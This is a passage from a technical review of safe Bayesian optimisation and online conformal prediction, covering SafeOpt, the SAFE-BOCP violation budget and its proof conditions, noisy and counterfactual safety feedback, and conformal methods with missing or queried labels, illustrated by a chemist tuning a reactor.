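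If a function changes abruptly in the unsafe region, its norm over the whole input range may be large. Near the point where a controller becomes unstable, for instance, a tiny change in a setting can have a large effect. Tokmak and colleagues therefore also estimate separate norms for small boxes around the inputs already tried, where the function may be smoother. This allows bolder exploration and makes problems with more inputs manageable, but the assumption about random functions must then hold in every box.

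### Noise with heavy tails

The formulas for β also assume that large measurement errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution, and that the noise is equally strong at every input. Radar and lidar sensors can violate the first assumption, and a machine that vibrates more at some settings violates the second. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, December 2025) applies the scenario approach to the noise instead of the norm.

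In each round, their algorithm draws random samples from the noise distribution and takes the largest absolute value as a limit on that round's error. The multiplier β is the norm plus a term that grows with the combined size of these limits. With a single unknown function and the settings used in the experiments, the algorithm needs 71 samples in the first round and 145 in the fiftieth. A computer generates the samples, so they require no extra trials.

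The theorem states that, under these settings, all trials are safe with at least 90% probability. However, the proof limits the chance of underestimating the noise to 10% in each round separately, and these chances can add up over a long search. One underestimate does not necessarily cause a violation, because β depends on the noise from all rounds together, but the proof does not calculate the combined risk.

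In a simulated problem with heavy-tailed noise that grew with the input, the new method stayed safe and a standard one did not. The comparison exaggerates the standard method's weakness, because that method was configured for noise thousands of times smaller than the actual noise over most of the range. The new method also tuned a simulated robot arm for 200 trials without a violation.

The user must be able to sample from the true noise distribution, or from one with heavier tails, and must still know the function's norm. In the artificial problems, the researchers scaled the function so that its norm was 1. They used the same value for the robot arm, where the true norm was unknown.

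## Bayesian optimisation with a violation budget

SafeOpt is designed to avoid all violations, but its proof depends on a norm bound that the chemist cannot check. SAFE-BOCP, which Zhang and colleagues built from SafeOpt and online conformal prediction, does not need the norm bound but allows some violations. The chemist decides in advance what share of her trials may be unsafe, and the algorithm keeps her within that share no matter how the pressure margin depends on temperature. Two earlier methods also used a violation budget, but Zhang and colleagues point out that neither came with a formal guarantee.

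The basic version needs exact measurements of the margin, so that she always knows whether a trial was unsafe. A second version handles noisy measurements.

### How past violations set β

SAFE-BOCP chooses trials in the same way as SafeOpt and changes only the source of the width multiplier β. SafeOpt fixes β before the search begins. SAFE-BOCP recalculates it every round from a counter c_t, which Zhang and colleagues call the excess violation rate. If e_t is 1 when the trial in round t was unsafe and 0 when it was safe, the update is

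c_{t+1} = c_t + η(e_t − a),

where a is an internal target, usually a little stricter than α. This is the update from adaptive conformal inference, with unsafe trials in place of missed intervals. An unsafe trial raises the counter by η(1 − a), and a safe one lowers it by ηa.

The counter then determines β through

β_t = F⁻¹((1 + c_t)/2),

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Counters below 0 count as 0 and counters above 1 count as 1. If the Gaussian process were correct, an interval of β_t standard deviations on either side of the mean would contain the true margin with probability c_t. A counter of 0.95 therefore gives the usual 95% interval, with β = 1.96. A counter of 1 gives an infinite β, and the safe set shrinks to the seed set.

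The table applies this map to the chemist's earlier example, in which her only measurement was a margin of 2 bar at 150 °C.

| Counter | β | Farthest she may go from 150 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 0 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 21.4 degrees |
| 0.9 | 1.64 | 13.5 degrees |
| 0.99 | 2.58 | 9.7 degrees |
| 0.999 | 3.29 | 7.9 degrees |
| 1 or more | infinite | 0 degrees |

The starting value c_1 affects how far the first trial can be from the seed. At c_1 = 0, β is 0, so any temperature with a positive predicted margin counts as safe. After one good measurement, her model predicts a positive margin everywhere. SafeOpt's selection rule favours the most uncertain candidate, so if her range runs from 140 to 200 °C, her first trial could be at 200 °C, where she has almost no information. Setting c_1 to 0.95 would keep that trial within 12 degrees of the seed.

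The objective can have its own multiplier. Zhang and colleagues fixed it at 3 in their synthetic experiments because it has no effect on safety, but it does affect the search. If the chemist also set the yield's multiplier to 0, the only possible optimiser would be the setting with the highest predicted yield. After one trial, that setting could be the seed itself, and she might repeat it for the whole campaign.

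### Why the violations stay within the budget

In a campaign of 50 trials, adaptive conformal inference can exceed its target by more than the target itself. SAFE-BOCP deducts the excess from the target in advance, which is possible because the user fixes the number of trials, T, before starting. The internal target is

a = (αT − 1 − (1 − c_1)/η)/(T − 1).

To prove the bound, let N be the number of violations before round t. Adding up the updates gives

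c_t = c_1 + η(N − a(t − 1)).

A violation in round t is possible only if c_t is below 1, because otherwise the algorithm may try only the seed set. Rearranging this condition gives

N < a(t − 1) + (1 − c_1)/η.

Now take t to be the round of the last violation. The total for the campaign is N + 1, so it is less than a(t − 1) + (1 − c_1)/η + 1. If a is not negative, replacing t with T cannot make this expression smaller. The definition of a then turns it into exactly αT:

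total violations < a(T − 1) + (1 − c_1)/η + 1 = αT.

The violation rate is therefore below α. If there were no violations, the bound holds trivially.

The guarantee is pathwise and does not depend on the shape of the constraint function, the kernel or the accuracy of the Gaussian process. Because the inequality is strict, the chemist can never use the last violation in her budget if αT is a whole number. With T = 50 and α = 0.1, she will have at most 4 violations, although she was prepared to accept 5.

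### A worst case over 50 trials

Suppose she uses these values with η = 2 and a counter that starts at 0. The internal target is (5 − 1 − 0.5)/49, or 1/14. Each violation raises the counter by 13/7, and each safe trial lowers it by 1/7. In the worst case, every trial outside the seed set is unsafe.

| Rounds | Counter | Trials | Violation rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | violation | 100% |
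| 2–8 | falls from 13/7 to 1 | seed set | 12.5% |
| 9 | 6/7 | violation | 22.2% |
| 10–22 | falls from 19/7 to 1 | seed set | 9.1% |
| 23 | 6/7 | violation | 13.0% |
| 24–36 | falls from 19/7 to 1 | seed set | 8.3% |
| 37 | 6/7 | violation | 10.8% |
| 38–50 | falls from 19/7 to 1 | seed set | 8.0% |

The violation in round 1 sends her back to the seed set for 7 rounds. Each later violation sends her back for 13 rounds, because the counter was close to 1 each time. She ends with 4 violations, and a fifth could not have come before round 51.

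She meets her safety target but learns very little, since 46 of the 50 trials are on settings she already knew to be safe. If the seed set contains only one setting, those 46 trials all repeat an earlier measurement. With a better model, the guarantee would be the same, but more of the new settings she tried would be safe, so she would run fewer trials on the seed set.

Part of this waste is avoidable. When measurements are exact and the reactor does not change, any setting that has passed one trial is as safe as the seed, so the chemist could add it to her fallback set without weakening the proof. SAFE-BOCP, as Zhang and colleagues define it, however, falls back only on the original seed set.

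The counter falls after every safe trial and has no lower limit. In a search that goes well, it can drop far below zero, so β stays at 0 and the search takes as much risk as the rule allows. A long safe run can therefore allow several violations in quick succession.

### The condition on the step size

Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for every target rate above zero, and their algorithm accepts any positive step size and any starting value below 1. But the proof needs a non-negative internal target, which means that

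αT ≥ 1 + (1 − c_1)/η.

If a is negative, the counter rises after safe trials as well as unsafe ones, so the step from t to T in the proof fails and the guarantee can fail too. Suppose the chemist keeps T = 50, α = 0.1 and c_1 = 0 but reduces the step size to 0.1. The right-hand side is then 11, but her budget is only 5. The internal target is −6/49, and each violation raises the counter by just 0.112. After 8 violations in a row the counter is at 0.898, so a ninth is still possible. That would bring her violation rate to 18%, nearly twice her target.

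The next table gives the internal target and the worst case for several step sizes, assuming that each violation comes as early as the counter permits. Everything else is unchanged.

| η | Internal target | Rounds with violations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.122 | 1 to 9 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 to 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.041 | 1, 2, 3 and 26 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 1, 9, 23 and 37 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.080 | 1, 13, 25 and 38 | 4 |

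At η = 0.25, the smallest step that the proof allows here, the internal target is zero. The counter therefore never falls, and after 4 violations the algorithm never leaves the seed set again. The chemist could get the same limit by applying this cap directly, without the counter. A larger step spaces out her exploration, because after a violation she must complete experiments without another one before she can explore again. However, it also makes β change abruptly. With η = 10, one violation can take the counter from 0 to 9.2, and β goes directly from 0 to infinity.

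No step size makes the theorem true when αT is below 1, because even one violation then breaks the target. With 50 trials and a target of 1%, for example, a single violation gives a rate of 2%. The counter starts below 1, so β is finite in the first round and that trial could be unsafe. A user with such a target has to stay in the seed set from the beginning.

Strict targets therefore need long campaigns. With η = 2 and a counter starting at 0, αT must be at least 1.5, which takes 15 trials for a target of 10%, 150 for 1% and 1,500 for 0.1%. Conformal risk control has a similar limitation.

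The condition is easy to overlook when choosing a step size by trial and error. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) extended SAFE-BOCP and chose η = 0.2 after preliminary tests with 100 rounds. If the counter starts at 0, this step size requires a budget of at least 6 violations. The paper lowered its 10% target to about 9% or 8% to allow for estimation error, which still left a large enough budget. A 50-round campaign with the same step size and a 10% target would have a budget of only 5, and the proof would no longer apply.

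### The seed set, the horizon and the recommended setting

The guarantee depends on the seed set being safe. The chemist could replace the Gaussian process with random guesses about which settings are safe, and her violation rate would still stay below α. But if the seed setting were unsafe, every return to it would add a violation, which would make the algorithm choose it again, and all 50 trials could be unsafe. SAFE-BOCP removes one of SafeOpt's two major assumptions but keeps the other, that a safe starting set is known.

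This is a good exchange for most applications, because a chemist can test a seed setting directly but not a norm bound. Years of running a plant at 150 °C also provide strong evidence about that temperature.

The bound holds at the planned horizon but not necessarily before it. In the worst case above, the violation rate was over 10% after rounds 1, 9, 23 and 37. If the chemist ran out of money after round 37, she would have had 4 violations in 37 trials, or 10.8%, which is within her budget of 5 violations but over her 10% limit. Continuing past round 50 is safer than stopping early, as long as she leaves the internal target unchanged, because each extra round adds only 1/14 to the number of violations the counter permits but 1/10 to the number allowed by her 10% limit.

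After the last trial, SAFE-BOCP recommends a setting for future use, but the guarantee does not cover it. The algorithm uses SafeOpt's rule to pick this setting from the final safe set, which depends on the last value of the counter. In the worst case above, that value is 6/7, which gives β = 1.47. She may never have tried the recommended setting, in which case the only evidence that it is safe comes from the model. This is a serious problem if she intends to run the reactor at that setting for a year. If her measurements are exact, she can easily fix it by testing the recommended setting once before adopting it, or by choosing the best setting that has already passed a trial. The extra test could itself be a violation, so she should leave room for it in her budget.

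The counter also does not measure severity. It rises by the same amount whether the pressure exceeds the limit by 0.01 bar or by 10 bar. Avery and colleagues, whose motivating example is a clinical trial, stress that controlling the violation rate alone is not enough for most high-risk applications. They suggest replacing the violation rate with other losses, as Feldman and colleagues did for prediction sets, but leave this to future work.

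When measurements are exact, the proof also works for any loss between 0 and 1 that is always 0 on the seed set, with the sum of the losses replacing the count of violations. A single trial can add at most 1 to this sum, so the same steps show that the total stays below αT. The chemist could use the excess pressure in bar divided by 5, capped at 1. Five trials that each exceeded the limit by 1 bar would then add as much to the sum as one that exceeded it by 5 bar. She would still have no protection against a single catastrophic trial, because an excess of 50 bar would add no more than one of 5 bar.

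### Tests on artificial functions and film ratings

The theorem already bounds the violation rate when its condition holds, so the main purpose of an experiment is to measure how well the search still performs. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the optimality ratio, the objective value at the recommended input divided by the best value at any safe input.

In the first test, the input was a single number, the objective was a random draw from a Gaussian process, and the constraint was a fixed function with a norm of 1.69. Each search had 25 trials, a step size of 2 and a target of 10%, and the results are averages over 1,000 runs. Zhang and colleagues ran each algorithm with the correct kernel and with one whose length scale was three times too long, which made the modelled functions much smoother than the real ones.

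| Method and kernel | Violation rate | Optimality ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, correct kernel and large enough norm bound | 0% | about 85% |
| SafeOpt, wrong kernel | above target | higher than SAFE-BOCP's |
| SAFE-BOCP, correct kernel | below 10% | 84.5% |
| SAFE-BOCP, wrong kernel | below 10% | about 87.5% |

SafeOpt also made unsafe trials when the kernel was correct but the norm bound was too low. SAFE-BOCP met its target in every case. Its violation rate stayed within targets of 10%, 20% and 30%, and its optimality ratio improved as the target rose.

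SAFE-BOCP offered no advantage in this test to a user who knows the right kernel and a valid norm bound, because SafeOpt found equally good inputs without any violations. SAFE-BOCP is useful for users who lack that knowledge, which is nearly everyone, judging by Fiedler and colleagues' argument about the norm.

The higher ratio with the wrong kernel is harder to interpret because the optimality ratio measures the objective value of the recommended input, but not whether that input is safe. The theorem does not cover the recommendation either, so some of the improvement could come from recommending unsafe inputs. The short campaign also leaves little room to recover from a violation. If the counter started at 0, a violation in the first round would send the next 12 trials, half of those remaining, to the seed set.

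The second test used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from 943 users. Zhang and colleagues described each film by 20 numbers learned from the ratings of 200 users. The algorithms then recommended films to 10 other users for 100 rounds each. A recommendation was unsafe if the user had given the film fewer than 4 stars out of 5. Each search started from one film the user had rated 4. The norm of a real user's rating function is unknown, so Zhang and colleagues gave SafeOpt a bound of 3, following earlier work.

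SafeOpt recommended films with ratings below 4, so it missed its target of zero. SAFE-BOCP kept the share of such films within every target tested. However, the test was easier than many safety problems for two reasons. First, the objective and the constraint were the same quantity, the rating minus 4, so the algorithm never had to give up reward to stay safe. Second, the step size of 10 makes the algorithm return to the seed film for long periods. With a target of 10% and a counter starting at 0, one bad recommendation in the first round would lead to 10 rounds of the same film. Those repeats count as safe recommendations, although a real user would soon tire of them.

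### Conformal methods that improve the objective model

Other researchers have combined conformal prediction with Bayesian optimisation to correct the model of the objective, so that the search wastes fewer trials on false predictions. None of their methods includes a safety constraint, so their coverage guarantees do not keep violations within a budget.

The earliest of these methods, from *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (Stanton, Maddox and Wilson, 2022), addresses feedback shift by correcting the model in three steps.

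1. For a candidate input, consider many possible outcomes. Add each one to the data in turn, update the model, and score every data point by how likely the updated model makes it.
2. Keep an outcome in the conformal set if the points that score no better than it, including itself, have a total weight above α. The weights favour past inputs that resemble those the search is likely to choose next.
3. Build a new predictive distribution that spreads a probability of 1 − α evenly over the conformal set and leaves the rest to the original model. Use it to calculate the expected benefit of trying the candidate.

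At α = 1 the method is ordinary Bayesian optimisation. A smaller α directs the search towards regions where past data support the predictions. The search then avoids inputs with unreliable predictions, but not necessarily dangerous ones, because a dangerous input can have a very reliable prediction.

The weights are the weak point because they require the same ratio of probabilities that Fannjiang and colleagues used, and in most searches nobody can write this ratio down. Stanton and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell past inputs from likely future ones. But the likely future inputs depend on the corrected model, which depends on the weights, so they have to update the model and the weights together. They also acknowledge that the coverage guarantee does not apply to data the search has collected.

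The method nevertheless worked well in tests. On two artificial functions with 20 inputs each, all the initial data came from one corner of the input space, which created a large shift. The ordinary model's intervals had reasonable coverage on held-out past data, but their coverage at newly chosen inputs varied wildly. The conformal sets stayed close to their intended coverage in both cases. The search progressed about as fast as ordinary Bayesian optimisation, so the gain was in the reliability of the predictions. In two further tests, where the noise varied between inputs but the model assumed it was constant, the conformal method found better solutions in fewer trials than two methods designed for such noise.

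Online updates avoid the need for weights. *Online Calibrated and Conformal Prediction Improves Bayesian Optimization* corrects the model after each trial and reports faster convergence on standard test functions and in hyperparameter tuning. The method adjusts the model's quantiles with the adaptive conformal inference update, as Kim, Zecchin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Localized Online Conformal Prediction*. In the long run, the chosen share of outcomes falls below each quantile, but this guarantee extends to the objective itself only if measurements are noise-free.

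Kim and colleagues extended this approach to noisy measurements and let the correction differ between regions. After a miss, their method widens the intervals everywhere, but most near the input that caused the miss. A single correction for the whole input space can leave intervals too wide in one region and too narrow in another. This is a particular problem when the search concentrates on a few promising regions.

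The guarantee limits the long-run share of measurements outside the intervals to α + κ plus a term that shrinks as 1/√T, where κ is the largest value of the kernel that controls the local part of the correction. The limit is at least twice as large for the true objective value rather than the noisy measurement. Without the local part, κ is zero. But in the experiments κ was between 2 and 5, so the limit was above 200% and ruled nothing out. The step sizes also shrank far more slowly than the theorem requires. The experiments are therefore the only evidence for the local correction.

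In those experiments, the method searched for the peak of an artificial function with two inputs over 50 rounds. Without noise, the local correction made little difference. When the noise grew with distance from the peak, the local version finished on average less than half as far from the optimum as the version with a single correction, though over only 7 runs. In a simulated mobile network, the method set the power and antenna tilt of base stations serving drones and people on the ground. Average capacity was about 10% higher with the local correction than without it, and about 20% higher than with either of the two earlier conformal methods.

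These methods count a miss whenever an outcome falls outside its interval, even when the outcome is better than expected. SAFE-BOCP counts only unsafe trials, so a surprisingly wide pressure margin does not make the chemist more cautious. The proof for SAFE-BOCP makes no assumptions about the objective model, so she could still combine the two kinds of method, using any of these corrections to predict the yield while the counter limits her violations.

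## When safety feedback is noisy, missing or counterfactual

The proof for SAFE-BOCP assumes that the chemist learns after every trial whether it was unsafe. But a real pressure gauge is noisy, so a trial that broke the limit by 0.05 bar can look safe. Doctors who give a patient a new drug never see how that patient would have done with standard care. The operators of a filter for harmful requests may never find out whether the requests it let through were harmful. Researchers have adapted online methods to each of these situations, but the adapted methods need extra assumptions or give weaker guarantees.

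### A buffer for noisy readings

Zhang and colleagues handle noise with a second version of SAFE-BOCP. It flags a trial as unsafe whenever the reading falls below a positive buffer w, and it counts these flags instead of true violations. The buffer must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm flags every unsafe trial in the campaign.

At an unsafe setting the true pressure margin is below zero, so the reading can reach w only if the noise exceeds w. Let p be the probability of such a large error. If the noise is independent from trial to trial, the algorithm catches every unsafe trial with probability at least (1 − p)^T, even if all T trials are unsafe. Setting this equal to 1 − δ gives

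p = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T).

For T = 25 and δ = 0.1, p is about 0.0042. Gaussian noise exceeds 2.6 standard deviations with this probability, so that is the buffer. For the chemist's 50 trials, p falls to 0.0021 and the buffer grows to 2.9 standard deviations. If her gauge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 bar, she must count any reading below 0.29 bar as a violation. The noise need not be Gaussian, but she must know an upper limit on the probability of large positive errors.

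The buffer makes good settings near the limit harder to try. A setting with a true margin of 0.2 bar is safe, but the algorithm would flag it about 80% of the time. She could halve the buffer by averaging four independent readings in each trial.

### False alarms at the safe seed

Zhang and colleagues prove their guarantee in two steps, arguing that the share of flagged trials is certain to be at most α, as in the noiseless version, and that with probability 1 − δ there are at least as many flags as violations. The claim of certainty is wrong. A trial at the seed could never count as a violation in the noiseless version, but a noisy reading at a safe seed can fall below the buffer, so the counter can keep rising even while the algorithm tries nothing else.

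Their synthetic experiment has 25 trials, a target of 10%, a step size of 2 and a seed whose true constraint value is 0.946. If the counter starts at 0, the internal target a is 1/24. The table shows how often Gaussian noise would trigger a false alarm at this seed, and how the counter would then move on average.

| Noise variance | Buffer | False alarms at the seed | Average change in the counter per seed trial |
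|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.26 | almost never | −0.08 |
| 0.04 | 0.53 | 1.8% | −0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.59 | 5.5% | +0.03 |
| 0.10 | 0.83 | 36% | +0.64 |

At a variance of 0.1, a campaign that never left the seed would produce about 9 flags in 25 trials, a rate of 36%, even though it contained no violations.

We can still bound the number of true violations by counting only the flags before the last one. Let t be the round of that last violation. Its trial was outside the seed set, so the counter was below 1. This limits the number of flags before round t exactly as it limited the number of violations in the noiseless proof. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm flagged every violation, so the number of violations is at most one more than the number of flags before round t. If a is not negative, the rest of the noiseless proof still applies and shows that the number of true violations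 is below αT.

Flags after round t do not matter, because no violations follow them. False alarms before round t only use up part of the allowance.

The same count also bounds the expected number of violations. Each missed violation adds at most one to the total, and the expected number of misses is at most pT. In the chemist's campaign that is 0.1, so her expected number of violations is below 5.1. Her expected violation rate is at most 10.2%, far below the 19% that the high-probability guarantee alone would allow. If she cares only about the expected rate, she can use a smaller buffer. For example, setting α to 8% and p to 2% keeps the expected rate below 10% with a buffer of 2.05 standard deviations instead of 2.9.

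False alarms do not reduce safety, but they can end the search. At a variance of 0.1, a flag in the first round would keep the algorithm at the seed until it had completed 12 trials there without another flag. The probability of 12 unflagged trials in a row is about 0.5%, and a second flag would keep the algorithm at the seed for the rest of the campaign.

The remedy is to ignore flags at settings already known to be safe. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) applies this idea to prediction sets. When a set contains every possible outcome, any report of a miss must be false, so the method updates as if it had received the correct report. SAFE-BOCP would similarly record every seed trial as safe, whatever the gauge shows. Flags could then occur only while the counter was below 1, which would restore the original proof. The algorithm would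 also always return to exploring if *a* is positive and the campaign is long enough.

Filtering cannot correct false reports about other settings, and their effect depends on whether they are false alarms or overlooked misses. Suppose the target miss rate is 10% and each report is wrong with probability 5%. Online conformal prediction adjusts until the reported miss rate is 10%, so the true miss rate m satisfies 0.95m + 0.05(1 − m) = 0.1, which gives 5.6%. The method becomes too cautious because hits are much more common than misses, so most errors are false alarms, or hits reported as misses. When Wang and colleagues simulated such errors on CIFAR-100 images, the prediction sets grew with the error rate. But if a faulty sensor overlooks half of all misses and never raises a false alarm, the true miss rate settles at 20%. The buffer in SAFE-BOCP protects against overlooked violations by accepting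 more false alarms.

Wang and colleagues also propose measuring how often the reports are wrong. In some rounds, their method outputs either a set containing every outcome or an empty set, so the correct report is known in advance. It then uses the estimated error rate to correct later updates. On CIFAR-100, both this method and filtering reached the 90% target with much smaller sets than the standard method. A chemist could not copy the rounds with empty sets, because they would amount to deliberate violations, but she could run trials at the seed to learn how often the gauge raises false alarms.

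### Estimating the noise from samples

If the chemist does not know the noise distribution, she can estimate it from independent samples, for example by measuring a reference pressure many times. Zhang and colleagues take the share of n noise samples that exceed w and add an offset ψ. With probability at least 1 − exp(−2nψ²), this sum is an upper limit on the true probability that the noise exceeds w, for every w at once. The overall guarantee then holds with probability at least (1 − exp(−2nψ²))(1 − δ).

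This approach needs a lot of data because the offset alone must stay below the permitted p. For 95% confidence in the noise estimate, a 25-trial campaign needs about 85,000 samples and a 50-trial campaign about 340,000.

Most of this effort goes into estimating parts of the distribution that SAFE-BOCP never uses, because it needs a limit at only one value of w. If the noise is continuous and the chemist uses the largest of n samples as her buffer, the buffer is too small only if every sample falls below the correct value, which has probability (1 − p)^n. That probability is less than 5% with 711 samples for 25 trials, or 1,422 samples for 50 trials. Either way, the noise at the reference pressure must match the noise during trials, because a gauge that becomes less accurate in a hot reactor would make the buffer too small.

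### Tests with noisy readings

In the synthetic test, Zhang and colleagues simulated 10,000 campaigns with δ = 0.1 and gave SafeOpt a norm bound ten times the true norm. With the correct kernel, both methods met their safety targets, and their optimality ratios differed by at most 5%. With a kernel whose length scale was three times too long, SafeOpt met its target only when the noise variance was at least 0.1, while SAFE-BOCP did so at every noise level. SafeOpt became safer as noise increased because its formula for β includes the noise, which shrinks its safe set.

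SafeOpt had a stricter target in this comparison, since a single violation counted as a failure, while SAFE-BOCP was allowed two in 25 trials. The results at high noise are also weak evidence that SAFE-BOCP is useful. At a variance of 0.1, false alarms would probably keep it at the seed, where it could not fail, for most of the campaign.

The other test used 50-trial campaigns in the reactor simulation, where a trial was unsafe if selectivity was lower than yield. As with the film ratings, the norm of the constraint was unknown and SafeOpt used a bound of 3. SafeOpt again met its target only when the noise was large, while SAFE-BOCP met its target throughout. Each campaign started at a random setting known to be safe. Some of these starting points may have been close to the limit, where false alarms are most common.

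### Comparing with care the patient did not receive

More accurate measurement cannot help when a safety constraint depends on an outcome that never happened. Avery and colleagues consider a trial of a drug to lower blood pressure. A treatment is safe if it lowers the patient's blood pressure by at least as much as standard care would have, minus a tolerance d. Each patient receives only one of the two treatments, so nobody can observe both outcomes.

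Their method, SafeOpt with Counterfactual Policy Constraints, replaces the missing outcome with a cautious estimate.

1. Collect outcomes from patients under standard care, and split the records into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train a model to predict the outcome under standard care. For each calibration patient, compute the actual outcome minus the predicted one.
3. Use split conformal prediction on these differences to find an upper bound U, which a new patient's outcome under standard care exceeds with probability at most ε.
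4. After giving a patient a new treatment, flag the trial if the outcome is below U − d. Pass the flag to the SAFE-BOCP counter.

When the algorithm chooses standard care, it records the trial as safe without using any estimate. The noisy version of SAFE-BOCP lacks this filter.

Suppose the model predicts that standard care would lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 points, and the 99% conformal bound adds 6. With a tolerance of 2, the new drug must lower it by at least 14 points to avoid being flagged as a violation. A drug that lowers it by 12 points is probably better than standard care for this patient, but the algorithm still flags it.

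A violation goes unnoticed only if the outcome under standard care would have been above U. To leave room for these cases, Avery and colleagues reduce the target from α to

α′ = (α − ε)/(1 − ε).

For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this gives 9.09%. If the new treatment must match several standards of care, each standard needs its own bound, and the values of ε add up. With four standards at ε = 0.01 each, a target of 5% shrinks to about 1%. The target in the blood pressure example is only 1%, so ε = 0.01 would reduce it to zero.

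The formula assumes that a failed bound is no more likely in an unflagged trial than in a flagged one. Without this assumption, the chances of a flag and of a failed bound add up, so the safe choice is α′ = α − ε, which is 9% in the example. The difference is small, so a cautious user has little reason to rely on the formula.

Avery and colleagues' theorem is that, in each round, the treatment is safe with probability at least 1 − α. However, the counter limits only the number of flags over a whole campaign, so the risk to a particular patient can exceed α. With the simpler adjustment, their argument does show that the campaign's expected violation rate is at most α. This bound assumes that the conformal guarantee holds for each patient and that SAFE-BOCP's step-size condition is met.

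### When past patients differ from new ones

The method has to calibrate U in advance because it cannot correct for errors in an outcome it never observes. The guarantee for U therefore requires the calibration patients to be exchangeable with the trial patients, an assumption SAFE-BOCP does not need. If the populations differ in a known way, Avery and colleagues reweight the calibration records. For example, if a quarter of the calibration patients are over 65 but half of the trial patients are, each older patient's record gets a weight of 2 and each younger patient's a weight of ⅔. If the past patients were treated under another policy, the weight is the trial policy's probability of choosing the recorded treatment divided by the past policy's probability of choosing it.

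Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this kind of reweighting in 2019, and *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2020) applied it to outcomes under treatments that patients did not receive. Reweighting can correct only for recorded differences. *Asymptotically Efficient Conformal Inference for Individual Treatment Effects under Multivalued Treatments* (2026) states the necessary assumption that, after accounting for the recorded characteristics, the treatment a patient received is unrelated to how well she would have done. If doctors gave standard care to patients who seemed frail, and nobody recorded frailty, the model would underestimate how well other patients would do on standard care, so U would be too low and harmful treatments would pass. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (2021) develops a robust version of the method for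 when the weights are not known exactly.

If the population changes suddenly, Avery and colleagues pause the trial, observe new patients and recalculate the weights. For gradual change, they give recent records more weight and use standard care in every other round to collect new ones. This keeps U up to date but leaves only half the rounds for testing new treatments.

They tested the method in campaigns of about 100 rounds, with a target of 10% and ε = 0.01. In the reactor simulation, standard care was a random temperature between 100 and 120 °C and a random pH between 0.7 and 0.9. In the test on MovieLens film ratings, the algorithm searched for less popular films that a user would rate about as highly as one of the five most popular. In both tests, they could use the outcome under standard care for scoring, although the algorithm had no access to it.

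The share of flagged trials stayed below the target, and only a few of the flagged trials were true violations. A version of the algorithm given the outcomes under standard care came closer to its limit, while ordinary Bayesian optimisation far exceeded it. Raising the tolerance improved results and reduced returns to standard care. Each result is an average over only 10 random seeds, enough to detect these large differences but not a small excess over the target.

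In a sensitivity analysis on artificial data, noise or a poor model widened the bounds and made the algorithm revert to standard care more often, but the violation rate stayed below the target. Wrong weights, however, broke the guarantee, and the problem worsened as the calibration and trial populations overlapped less.

In another test, a patient characteristic jumped from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of 4 to 5. Violations were most frequent when the jump came early and the algorithm did not correct for it. The version that corrected for the jump stayed below the target. Reweighting old records alone could not have achieved this, because none of them fell in the new range. The method also had 100 new calibration points, which a real trial might not be able to collect.

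Weighting errors are dangerous because the flags depend on the same faulty bound, so the counter cannot detect them. One check is to use rounds of standard care, which reveal the outcome that U was supposed to bound, to see how often that outcome exceeds U.

### Labels that arrive only sometimes

Prediction sets raise a similar problem when someone has to supply the correct answer. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, study a robot that learns from a person who corrects only some of its actions. If the correct action becomes known with probability p, their update in those rounds is

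λ_{t+1} = λ_t + (η/p)(e_t − α),

and λ stays the same in all other rounds. Dividing by p makes up for the missing labels, as in the method of Talli and colleagues for checking a robot's state.

Zhao and colleagues state a bound on the miss rate for every data sequence, but it can hold only on average over which labels arrive, because there is always some chance that none do. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) describes the guarantee in this weaker form. In a test on Amazon's share price with 10% of the labels, large steps produced very wide intervals, while smaller steps kept coverage near 90% with much narrower intervals.

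*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* considers a setting where the method receives the true label only when its prediction set contains it, so a missing label still indicates a miss. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) removes even this information. In each round, its method either outputs a prediction set or asks for the correct label, so it never receives feedback on whether the sets it outputs were right. A safety monitor for a language model can work this way if it either classifies a request itself or passes it to a person.

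### Online conformal prediction with queries

The method of Skalse and colleagues chooses from a fixed list of M caution levels between 0 and 1. At level λ, the prediction set contains every label whose predicted probability is within λ of the highest. Level 0 includes only the most likely label, or labels if there is a tie, and level 1 includes every label. A set that contains the true label receives a reward of 1 − λα, while a miss or a query receives nothing. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of each level's total reward.

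1. With probability p, ask for the correct label instead of making a prediction. The label shows what reward R each level would have earned, so add 1 − (1 − R)/p to each level's estimate.
2. Otherwise, choose a level at random, strongly favouring those with high estimates, and output its set. Then add 1 to every estimate.

The estimates are correct on average even though the algorithm never sees the result of a prediction. The expected addition is (1 − p) + p − (1 − R), which equals R. For example, if p = 0.05 and a level would earn R = 0.9, its estimate falls by 1 in a query round and rises by 1 in the others, for an average of 0.9.

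With p = T^(−1/3) and a suitable learning rate, the expected total reward falls short of the best fixed level's by at most T^(2/3)(2√(ln M) + 1). Level 1 never misses, so the best level earns at least 1 − α per round. A set earns at most 1 if it contains the truth and nothing if it does not, so the share of rounds with a correct set is at least the average reward. Therefore

expected coverage ≥ 1 − α − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3).

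This bound holds for a finite number of rounds, but it approaches the target slowly. With 6 levels and 8,584 rounds, the allowance is 18 percentage points, so a 90% target guarantees only 72%. Reducing the allowance to 1 point would take about 50 million rounds. With the settings used earlier and every label observed, adaptive conformal inference can exceed its quota by at most 21 misses over the same 8,584 rounds, or 0.24 points.

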